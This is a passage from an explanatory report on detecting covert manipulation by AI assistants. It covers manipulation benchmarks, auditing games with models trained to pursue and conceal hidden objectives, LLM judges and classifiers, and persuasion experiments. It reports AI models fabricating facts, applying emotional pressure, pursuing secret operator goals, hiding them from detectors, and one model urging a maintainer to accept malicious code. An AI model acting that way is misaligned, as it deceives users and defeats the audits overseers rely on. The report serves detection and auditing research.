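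The last candidate is a balance of views, which could mean equal space for each side or a match with public opinion. Equal space is simple to measure and suits questions about values, but on a question of fact it can give a weak argument as much space as a strong one. Someone also has to decide which sides to include, such as whether "abolish private landlords" counts as one. Surveys can measure public opinion, but the public can be wrong. Opinion also changes, and the Pew answers that Törnberg and Schimmel used date from 2017 to 2021.

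There may be no neutral answer. A reply about rent control has to start and stop somewhere, and whether it begins with rents, building or evictions suggests to the student what the subject is about. Törnberg and Schimmel could not construct a neutral question either, because any wording hints at who is asking. They tried describing the person asking in three ways that gave no political leaning. A student doing civics homework got practically the same answers as the plain questionnaire, while an "ordinary American" and a retiree got answers slightly further right. These differences were less than a tenth of the effect of the conservative introduction, so audits are still worth doing without a perfectly neutral question.

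The lack of an agreed neutral answer limits what testers can conclude. They can still show that the company's instruction makes answers lean against rent control 16 percentage points more often, because that finding about cause doesn't depend on which answer is right. To call the assistant biased, they need a standard of neutrality, and they should name the one they used. They can best protect their conclusion by comparing the assistant with several baselines. If it leans against rent control compared with its own underlying model, rival models and a text that both campaigns accepted, the company can't easily blame the choice of baseline.

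### Benchmarks that provoke manipulation

Several groups of researchers have built ready-made tests that try to provoke manipulative behaviour and give each model a score. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, produced 660 prompts for this purpose, some by hand and the rest with the help of language models. The prompts cover six "dark patterns", a term from web design for tricks that lead people to act against their own intentions:

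- favouring the developer's own products;
- posing as a friend to keep the user coming back;
- flattery and agreement;
- posing as a person;
- producing harmful content;
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

Three language models used as judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the replies from 14 models. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and flattery the rarest, at 13%. Average rates for individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are now old. The prompts were also written to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

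*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and to nearly 40 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, dark patterns appeared in about 28% of replies in Chinese and 29% in English. In English, Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on had the lowest rate, about 12%, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, about 44%. The fall from 48% in the first test to 29% in the second is not evidence of progress, because the categories, prompts and judges all changed. Attempts to keep the user attached were almost as common as before, appearing in 77% of replies in the first test and 75% of the English ones in the second.

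Both benchmarks score single replies, but much manipulation develops over a conversation. Yue and colleagues therefore had each of their 13 models talk for four turns with a simulated user, in 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, unclear rules, shopping, life plans and civic issues. A language model scored the models' use of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10 each, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30, significantly above the other nine. Those four were among the most capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 was just as capable and scored lower.

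The models tended to blur or redefine the issue in the early turns, invent facts or authorities in the middle, and try to influence the user's feelings towards the end. A test that stops after one reply would mostly detect the blurring. None of the 13,000 conversations contained a flat denial of something the user had experienced.

CogManip's instructions gave each model a hidden aim, a description of the user's weaknesses and an order never to mention that it was guiding the user. The scores therefore measure how a model pursues a secret aim set by somebody else, and are weak evidence of whether it would manipulate anyone unprompted. The instructions also explain some of the result, since one of the three most common strategies, posing as neutral while steering, is close to what they demanded. The judge's instructions discouraged scores of zero, and its scores agreed only moderately with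 those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.46).

For the same reason, CogManip is relevant to products like the study assistant, where the operator has set an aim. The researchers gave two models extra instructions. DeepSeek V3.2 used dependency and emotional blackmail more when told to prioritize a particular outcome, and less when told to prioritize objectivity and the user's autonomy. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user hardly changed with either instruction. Along with GPT-6.1-sol's refusal to push vouchers, this suggests that a school can lower its risk by asking which model an assistant runs on. But a benchmark score can't replace an audit of the assistant itself, because none of these tests includes the company's system prompt. Kran and colleagues list private system prompts among the things they could not test.

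### What access inside the company adds

An inspector with access to the company's files can read the system prompt. The inspector should ask for the complete text the model receives, including anything the software adds for particular users or subjects, because the published version may leave lines out, as xAI's did. A dated log of changes is nearly as useful, because it can show who added the sentence about rent control and whether they did so a week after the town announced its vote.

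An inspector who reads the instruction learns its aim but not its effect, since some models largely ignore such instructions. The inspector can measure the effect by deleting the instruction and repeating the matched questions. The new answers show how the model responds without the instruction, which is the baseline that outsiders find hardest to get.

If a slant comes from training rather than written instructions, inspectors can look for its source in the training data with semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. A search for "rent limits hurt tenants" would also find essays that make the point in other words. Finding a thousand such essays would suggest that they caused the slant, but someone would have to retrain the model without them to prove it, which is expensive.

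The third kind of access is to the model's internals, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these numbers into "features", some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Internals can contradict what a model writes. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that would not say that it knew a user's gender, although its internals showed strong signals for "female". An auditor could in principle use the same method to check what a model has inferred about a person who asks a political question.

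### The search for a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of these methods. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked four teams of researchers to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about some 50 quirks of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to answers that recommended films or urged people to vote, among other things. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit the quirks and conceal that it was doing so. When the model reminded users to vote without being asked, the reminder was therefore meant to earn a higher score.

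Three of the four teams found the objective. Auditors could find some clues without looking inside the model or its training data. When they made the model continue a sentence about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about the quirks. Making it write the user's next message did so in 1.2% of tries. Both methods require sending raw text to the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

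Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents later played the same game. A single agent found the objective only 13% of the time, held back by its tendency to fix on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Success depended heavily on tools for examining the model's internals and searching the training data. However, the developers had tuned the agents on this game, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

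Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found outside access even less useful in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder to keep its secret, and the two tricks that had worked for Marks and colleagues revealed almost nothing. One feature inside the model did become active when the model exploited a quirk, whether it was recommending a film or encouraging people to vote, but the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and nobody has shown that an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the feature.

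One planted objective is a narrow basis for conclusions, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. Several of these behaviours are forms of covert political or commercial influence, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, scepticism about laws to regulate AI, and self-promotion. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

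| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that force the first words of a reply | 51.6% |
| Changes to the internals meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do need it helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly hurt performance, on average, on the models with stronger training against confession. The apparent conflict with Anthropic's experience may be because the agents in *AuditBench* could not search the training data, which was one of the two methods most important to success in the earlier game. "Ordinary chat" also gave the agent more control than users of the study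 assistant have, because it could write its own system prompts.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles an extreme form of the audience-guessing problem. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it had the model write the users' messages, the model wrote messages in which users said they were Anthropic staff, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

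The average success rate across all tools was only 22% on the models that hid their behaviour best. A clean result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 20% of study assistants have a hidden aim. If an audit detects 58% of these with no false alarms, an assistant that passes still has a 9.5% chance of having one. If the audit detects only 22%, the chance is 16%, not much below the 20% chance before the audit.

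## Using automated judges to flag manipulative conversations

An audit shows how a system answers a tester's questions. The school that uses the study assistant, or an authority investigating it, may also have records of what the assistant told real students, often far more than anyone could read. Software can check them all and flag the conversations that look manipulative. How far a flag can be trusted depends on how often the software makes mistakes and on how rare manipulation is in the conversations it checks.

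### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

Developers train a classifier on texts labelled as manipulative or harmless, adjusting it until its output matches the labels. Classifiers take little computing power to run, but they tend to learn the subject of the examples along with the manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues trained one for each of their ten kinds of hidden intention. For example, they trained one on a chatbot that refused harmless questions about pizza, then tested it on a chatbot that refused questions about plants. The classifiers did very well on the subjects in their training examples, but most of them failed on new subjects.

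Classifiers do better when the manipulation always contains the same kind of evidence. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained classifiers to locate advertisements that a language model had inserted into a chatbot's answers. These classifiers were very effective, and mostly remained so when the researchers changed the style of the advertisements to evade them. Simpler classifiers, small enough to run in an ad blocker on a user's device, were much easier to evade. The good results are probably due to the fact that an advertisement usually has to name a product, whereas the study assistant's answers about rent control contain no comparable clue.

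An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a conversation and an instruction such as "Does this reply try to manipulate the user?" It needs no training examples, and an investigator can change what it looks for by rewriting the instruction. It can also use context, so it should work better on unfamiliar subjects.

### The hidden-intentions test

To measure how well LLM judges work, Srivastav and colleagues needed replies whose hidden intentions they already knew. They produced 4,000 prompts, 400 for each of the ten intentions. Half of the prompts triggered the intention, which the chatbot then expressed openly in its reply, and the other half got normal replies. Ten language models then judged the replies both as informed judges, which received a description of the intention to look for, and as uninformed judges, which only had to decide whether a reply contained any hidden intention.

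Two error rates describe the results. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of manipulative replies that it misses. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they were:

| Hidden intention | Example of a trigger | False positives, informed | False positives, uninformed | Missed, informed | Missed, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
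| Vague answers that commit to nothing | Questions about AI | 0.5% | 1% | 23% | 96% |
| False claims of expertise | Legal questions | 6% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Refusing harmless questions | Pizza | 24% | 25% | 1% | 32% |
| Invented consensus | Intermittent fasting | 0% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Unsafe computer code | Python programs | 34% | 12% | 6% | 28% |
| Product promotion | Cars (always Mercedes) | 13% | 32% | 32% | 4% |
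| Political slant | Immigration | 1% | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| Reinforcing the user's beliefs | Electric cars | 0% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| Emotional pressure | Guilt about food | 10% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| Disinformation | China | 10% | 25% | 12% | 2% |
| **Average** | | **10%** | **19%** | **12%** | **20%** |

The uninformed judge missed nearly all the vague answers, presumably because vagueness looks like caution unless the judge is told to watch for it. It caught more product promotion than the informed judge, but only by flagging many more harmless replies.

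Other models made very different mistakes. Without a description, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the hidden intentions and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless replies, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and wrongly flagged 66%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and neither was clearly better than GPT-4.1. Srivastav and colleagues later tested the newer GPT-5.4. Without a description, it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless replies, fewer than GPT-4.1, but missed 27% of the hidden intentions, more than GPT-4.1.

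The lack of definitions for the ten intentions explains only part of the uninformed judges' difficulty. When GPT-4.1 received all ten definitions at once, it missed only 9% of manipulative replies but wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones, including 88% of those in the political category. Each extra intention to look for adds another chance of a false alarm, as in an audit that checks for many slants at once. Running ten informed judges side by side would have the same drawback.

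The test was easier than real detection because each hidden intention was overt, fitted one of the ten descriptions and appeared in a single reply. The political replies, for instance, promoted extremist views, which are much easier to spot than true sentences about landlords. Some of the false positives may have been correct, because a reply can contain manipulation that the researchers didn't plant. Three people labelled a tenth of the replies without knowing the official labels, and their majority verdict disagreed with those labels about 5% of the time. The measured error rates are therefore approximate, especially the low ones.

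### Why most flags are wrong

Half of the replies in the test were manipulative, but this share (the prevalence) is probably much lower in ordinary use. Suppose it is 1%, and the informed GPT-4.1 judge reads 10,000 conversations. It flags 88 of the 100 manipulative ones and 10% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 990. The investigator receives 1,078 flags, of which only 88, about 8%, are correct.

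This share is the judge's precision. Bayes' rule, which combines the error rates with the prevalence, gives it directly:

precision = (1 − FNR) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − FNR) × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)]

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For the informed judge, this is 0.88 × 0.01 ÷ (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99), or 8.2%. The same judge has a precision of 90% if half of the conversations are manipulative, 49% if a tenth are, and less than 1% if one in a thousand is. At a prevalence of 1%, the judges compare as follows:

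| Judge | Informed? | False positives | Missed | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | Yes | 10% | 22% | 7% |
| o3 | No | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 66% | 2% | 1.5% |

For half of the flags to be right, the judge must produce as many correct flags as false ones. The informed GPT-4.1 judge would then need this false positive rate:

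FPR = (1 − FNR) × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) = 0.88 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.9%

Its actual rate is about 11 times higher. Even if the rate were as low as 0.9%, the hidden-intentions test could hardly confirm it, because people disagreed with about 5% of the test's labels.

The informed GPT-4.1 judge did better than average in the political category, where it wrongly flagged only about 1% of harmless replies (two of 195). That rate would give it a precision of 49%. But with so few false alarms to go on, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 4%, which would lower the precision to about 21%.

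A judge with low precision can still save reviewers time. A reviewer would have to read about 100 randomly chosen conversations to find a manipulative one, but only about 12 flagged ones. A single flag is still very weak evidence against an operator. Adding a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If two judges had these error rates and their errors were unrelated, 44% of the conversations that both flagged would be manipulative. In practice, language models probably misclassify many of the same conversations.

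### What pooled conversations can still show

To find out whether the study assistant steers students, an investigator does not need to know which conversations are manipulative. It may be enough to compare the share of flagged conversations with the share for a baseline, such as the same model without the company's instruction. The expected share is:

flagged share = (1 − FNR) × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

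With the informed GPT-4.1 judge, a system that never manipulates has a flagged share of 10%. A system that manipulates in 1% of conversations has a share of 10.78%. The difference is small but a large sample can reveal it. The formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.1078 × 0.8922) ÷ 0.0078² ≈ 24,000 conversations from each system

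A popular product produces that many quickly, but one school might not. If the prevalence is 0.1%, the number rises to about 2.3 million.

Judging only conversations on the suspected subject can save most of this effort. Suppose the assistant manipulates in 20% of conversations about rent control and hardly ever in others. The judge would then flag 25.6% of the rent control conversations instead of 10%, and about 90 of them from each system would be enough. An investigator who suspects a particular aim should therefore search for conversations on that subject before running the judge. These figures assume that the judge detects the assistant's slant as easily as it detected the overt replies in the test, which is optimistic when every sentence in a reply is true.

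A judge that is poor at finding individual cases can still be useful for pooled comparisons. The uninformed o3 judge misses half of all manipulation, but because it rarely flags harmless conversations, it needs about 24,000 conversations from each system. The uninformed GPT-4.1 judge misses far less manipulation but needs about 66,000.

Investigators can also work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence, with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for LLM judges:

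estimated prevalence = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

In the example, this is (0.1078 − 0.10) ÷ 0.78, which is 1%.

### When the judge's error rates differ between systems

Pooled comparisons depend on the judge having the same error rates for both systems. Suppose the study assistant never manipulates anyone, but writes in a warm style that the judge sometimes mistakes for emotional pressure. If this raises the false positive rate from 10% to 11%, the formula gives an estimated prevalence of 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or 1.3%. The investigator would report manipulation where there is none, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain.

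Differences of this size are likely. In the hidden-intentions test, the informed GPT-4.1 judge's false positive rate ranged from 0% for invented consensus to 34% for unsafe code. The judge could therefore flag a larger share of one honest assistant's conversations than another's just because the first gets more programming questions. Giving both assistants the same questions removes this problem, but differences in style remain.

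*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses real data to show how misleading it can be to assume that a judge's error rates are the same for both models being compared. The judges marked answers to exam questions as right or wrong, so the true results were known. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected the scores as if the error rates were equal, one judge's scores put Gemma 33 points behind and the other's put it 22 points behind. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in both cases, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by less.

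Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − FPR − FNR, known as Youden's J, separately for each system. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction formula divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates, so a low J is a warning, as is a J that differs between systems. A comparison can pass this check and still be misleading. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the corrected comparison still showed a clear gap between two models that were practically equal.

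The better remedy is for people to label a random sample of conversations from each system and use those labels to correct the judge separately for each one. This worked well in mathematics. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5. The samples also have to resemble the conversations under study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a conveniently chosen set of items will mislead if some kinds of items are harder to judge than others. It therefore draws the items for checking by the same method as the items for measurement.

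Human labels are expensive, but an investigator may need fewer than expected. Confirming that a judge's false positive rates on two systems don't differ by 0.78 points would take about 24,000 harmless conversations from each system, all labelled by people. If people could recognise manipulation perfectly, they could detect a prevalence of 1% by reading about 800 conversations from each. A modest random sample read by people may therefore be a better use of money than a judge and a very large sample, but only for manipulation that people can recognise.

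### Detecting hidden sales goals

Jiang and colleagues tested this kind of detection in their November 2026 study of assistants with hidden sales goals. They had 619,600 replies for which they knew the assistant's instructions. They trained classifiers to judge whether a reply that pushed an option exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as being short of money, and whether the push came from an operator's instruction or the model would have made it anyway.

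The classifiers were trained on nine downloadable models that were told to promote an option but were not told to hide this goal. The researchers then tested the classifiers on models that were also told to hide it. The table shows how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen reply of the kind it was meant to detect higher than a randomly chosen reply of the other kind. Guessing would give 50%.

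| Replies in the test | Exploits the customer's situation | Comes from an operator's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Open pushing, downloadable models | 89% | 95% |
| Open pushing, OpenAI and Google models | 92% | 94% |
| Hidden goal, downloadable models | 89% | 61% |
| Hidden goal, OpenAI and Google models | 90% | 53% |
| Goal hidden behind the tone of a caring friend | 87% | 88% |
| Goal hidden behind plain facts | 91% | 48% |

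Instructing the assistant to hide its goal did not hide the exploitation, but it made it nearly impossible to tell whether a push came from an instruction, especially when the assistant kept to plain facts, as the study assistant does. Two human annotators judged whether 50 pushes from the hidden-goal condition and pushes without any goal came from an instruction. On the hidden-goal items, they were right only 56% and 66% of the time. LLM judges without special training scored below 50%.

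A classifier trained on replies with hidden goals scored 95.5% on other replies of the same kind, so these replies do contain signs that a classifier can use. But it scored only 58% on replies that pushed openly, which suggests that it had learned one style of selling. Training on a mixture of open and hidden styles worked better overall. For the OpenAI and Google models, it raised the score on hidden goals from 53% to 84% and lowered the scores on the other styles by less than two points.

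An investigator can produce such training examples by giving hidden goals to downloadable models, but a real operator may hide a goal in some other way. When the researchers left one hiding style out of the training mixture, the score on that style was 14 to 20 points lower than when they included it. Hiding the goal also works against the operator, because the downloadable models pushed the option in only 26% of replies when they hid the goal, about half as often as when they could push it openly.

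These classifiers recognised exploitation better than LLM judges did. They classified 79% of pushes correctly from the reply alone and 83% when they could also read the customer's message, while untrained LLM judges averaged at most 62%. But the classifiers' flags are also less reliable when exploitation is rare. In a set of replies of which 9.1% were exploitative pushes, the best classifier found 67% of those pushes, and 65% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of replies were exploitative pushes and its error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

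The classifiers were also least reliable for the customers who most needed protection. On the downloadable models, one classifier missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who were short of money, compared with 10% of those aimed at other customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because a kind reply also mentions the customer's troubles, so sympathy and exploitation share many words. They recommend a lower threshold for flagging replies to vulnerable customers, or having people review those replies.

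An investigator who has only the transcripts can often show that an assistant exploited someone. To show that the operator was responsible, the investigator usually needs the system prompt or a comparison with how the assistant behaves without it. Under the EU ban, this evidence matters less where an authority can prove that the system had the effect of distorting behaviour, rather than that this was its objective. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals, so that investigators could look them up instead of guessing.

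### Better models, longer conversations and real logs

Better judges might solve the problem, but the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 in some categories. Without a description, it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless political replies, compared with 25% for GPT-4.1. But it missed 41% of the replies that reinforced the user's beliefs, compared with 17% for the older model, and practically all of the vague ones. More reasoning can make a judge less accurate, because it can produce arguments that a manipulative reply is harmless. Srivastav and colleagues often found such arguments in the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, one of the ten judges. Stronger models than GPT-5.4 now exist and may do better, but someone would have to measure their false positive rates before relying on them.

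Longer conversations give a judge more evidence but also more to overlook. The judge that Yue and colleagues used agreed only moderately with people, even though it could see the model's private thoughts, which an outside investigator rarely can. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined LLM judges of real multi-turn conversations with agents that handle transactions, and found that the judges recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of defects. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, which gave no information about how many defects there were. These defects were not manipulation, but a school that receives a report of zero flags should likewise conclude that the report doesn't show how much manipulation there was.

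The most promising new result comes from combining many answers in a different way. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a base model, a language model that can predict text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. Amram gave it a transcript that opened with a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and calculated how probable a particular answer was as the continuation. A second calculation used a neutral description:

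evidence from one answer = log(probability after the suspicious description) − log(probability after the neutral description)

Amram compared answers from an assistant instructed to secretly wish users harm with answers from the same model without that instruction, after removing any that looked suspicious. One answer usually provides only weak evidence, so Amram added up the results for 30. The total was higher for the secretly hostile assistant 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, used as an ordinary judge and asked which assistant had written the answers, scored 48%, no better than guessing. The answers evidently contained traces of the instruction that GPT-4.1 did not detect.

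This method could suit the study assistant, whose answers look harmless one at a time. The investigator would need a base model and a description of an assistant that secretly opposes rent control, but no labelled examples. However, Amram used small models and tested secret wishes to harm or befriend users and a love of certain animals or trains, not political slants. The method also requires the investigator to guess the hidden aim. And it detects an instruction, not an effect, since the hostile assistant was told to behave helpfully and did.

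Some of these problems are rare in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations, and the researchers worked with statistics and with summaries of groups of similar conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

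If the true prevalence is 0.076%, fewer than 1% of the flags from a judge with the informed GPT-4.1's error rates would be correct. But the Claude judge must have had a far lower false positive rate, because it gave the severe rating to only 0.076% of all conversations, and so wrongly to at most about 0.076% of the harmless ones. A strict threshold and a large share of technical conversations probably explain most of the difference from the 10% rate in the hidden-intentions test. Srivastav and colleagues' error rates are therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform on a particular company's traffic, and investigators should measure the rates on that traffic.

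It is less clear how many of the severe ratings were right. On a test set, more than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but the judge could still rate a conversation severe when a person would call it moderate. The first filter also missed more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked for potential harm to users' judgment rather than hidden aims, and much of what they found was flattery that users had asked for. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

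A similar analysis of the study assistant's logs could compare thousands of answers about rent control without exposing any student's essay. Someone would have to request that comparison, because a judge that rates each conversation separately would probably pass them all. The logs belong to the company that wrote the hidden instruction, so an outside investigator would need its cooperation or legal power to demand access.

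## Measuring effects on decisions and learning

An audit can show that the study assistant's answers lean against rent control, and a judge can flag conversations that look manipulative, but neither can show that any student changed her mind. Students may skim or distrust the answers, and some opposed rent control before they used the assistant.

The same gap exists in more alarming cases. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, describes a model that tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code during a test in the summer of 2026. The institute adds that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is or why it works.

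Surveying students before and after they use the assistant doesn't by itself show whether the assistant changed their opinions. If opposition to rent control rises from 50% to 58% over a term, the cause may be the assistant, the landlords' campaign or a story in the local paper. A randomised experiment in which half the students get the assistant without its hidden instruction avoids this problem, because the campaign and the newspaper reach both groups.

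An experiment needs about 605 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 58%, according to the formula for comparing two percentages. Few schools have that many. Students also show each other their answers, which reduces the difference between the groups. Researchers can limit this by assigning whole classes instead of individuals, but then they need even more students.

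### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments of this kind on the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and in each country ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments it might concern tax breaks for private schools or police use of facial recognition. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements. They then learned more in one of three ways:

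- by talking to Gemini, which had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear;
- by talking to Gemini when it had only a covert goal, with instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation;
- by turning over cards with short written arguments, with no AI involved.

Afterwards they gave their view again. Participants who started on the side opposite the promoted one counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started in the middle or on the promoted side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

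Two requests followed, one for action and one for money. The percentages below come from the study's counts, and those in bold differ from the percentages for the cards by more than chance would explain.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened their view | **56%** | **55%** | 47% |
| Changed sides | **49%** | **46%** | 31% |
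| Agreed to sign a petition | **40%** | **39%** | 34% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened their view | **49%** | **42%** | 17% |
| Changed sides | **65%** | **62%** | 35% |
| Asked to consult a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | **62%** | **60%** | 52% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened their view | 59% | **50%** | 58% |
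| Changed sides | **55%** | 41% | 46% |
| Asked to consult a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can look larger than they are. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not:

odds ratio = odds in the group that talked to the AI ÷ odds in the group that read cards

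In finance, the odds of changing sides were 327 ÷ 175 with the manipulative instructions and 153 ÷ 282 with the cards, an odds ratio of 3.44. But the share of people who changed sides was only 1.85 times as large with the manipulative instructions (65%) as with the cards (35%).

The effects on action and money were much smaller than those on beliefs, and some of them are hard to interpret. The petition always matched the participant's final view, so a model that changed more minds would collect more signatures for its side even if it made nobody more willing to act. In finance, participants staked their bonus on whatever plan they had just made. The rise from 52% to about 61% may mean that talking to an AI made people more confident in their plan, whichever fund it favoured. That effect would matter in an investment assistant, but it wouldn't show that the AI had steered people in a chosen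 direction.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they strengthened their views on policy and health less often, but committed themselves to action and money more often. These comparisons pooled all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they show that the samples behaved differently but don't show whether AI steers Indians more or less than Americans. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds in another.

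### What the slanted cards do to the comparison

The six arguments shown to each participant in the card group all favoured the same conclusion, just as the model did in the other groups. The experiment therefore measured how much more a slanted conversation moves people than slanted reading does, which is less than the total effect of the slant.

Suppose that 50% of students would vote against rent control after a balanced answer, 55% after a one-sided leaflet and 58% after talking to the study assistant. The assistant's effect would be 3 percentage points with the leaflet as the baseline and 8 with the balanced answer. Both numbers are correct, but a school that wants to know how the hidden instruction affects its students needs the second.

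This probably changed the apparent result in health. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), and 46% of the people who had preferred the other supplement changed sides after reading them, compared with 31% for the policy cards and 35% for the finance cards. Part of the model's poor result in health therefore reflects a stronger comparison. When the model had only a covert goal, fewer people strengthened their view than with the cards. This means that the reviews promoted the supplement more effectively than the model did, not that the model drove people away from it. The model also performed worse in health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive there, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

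Nobody in the study received balanced information, so it is impossible to know how many people would have changed sides anyway. Someone who answers 49 the first time and 51 the second has crossed the midpoint, but their opinion has barely changed. This affects all three groups about equally, so the differences between them still hold, but the raw percentages are a poor measure of how easily people change their minds.

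One advantage of the slanted cards is that every group received a one-sided case. The extra effect must therefore come from something about the conversation, such as its length, its replies to objections or the amount of argument, though the experiment can't separate these.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

In the policy experiments, an LLM judge checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. Yet with the instructions to manipulate, the model changed only slightly more minds (49% against 46%) and collected almost the same number of signatures.

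One explanation is that ordinary one-sided argument accounted for most of the effect in both groups. Another is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues had to revise them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A person's resistance may also have led the model to appeal to guilt, rather than the other way round.

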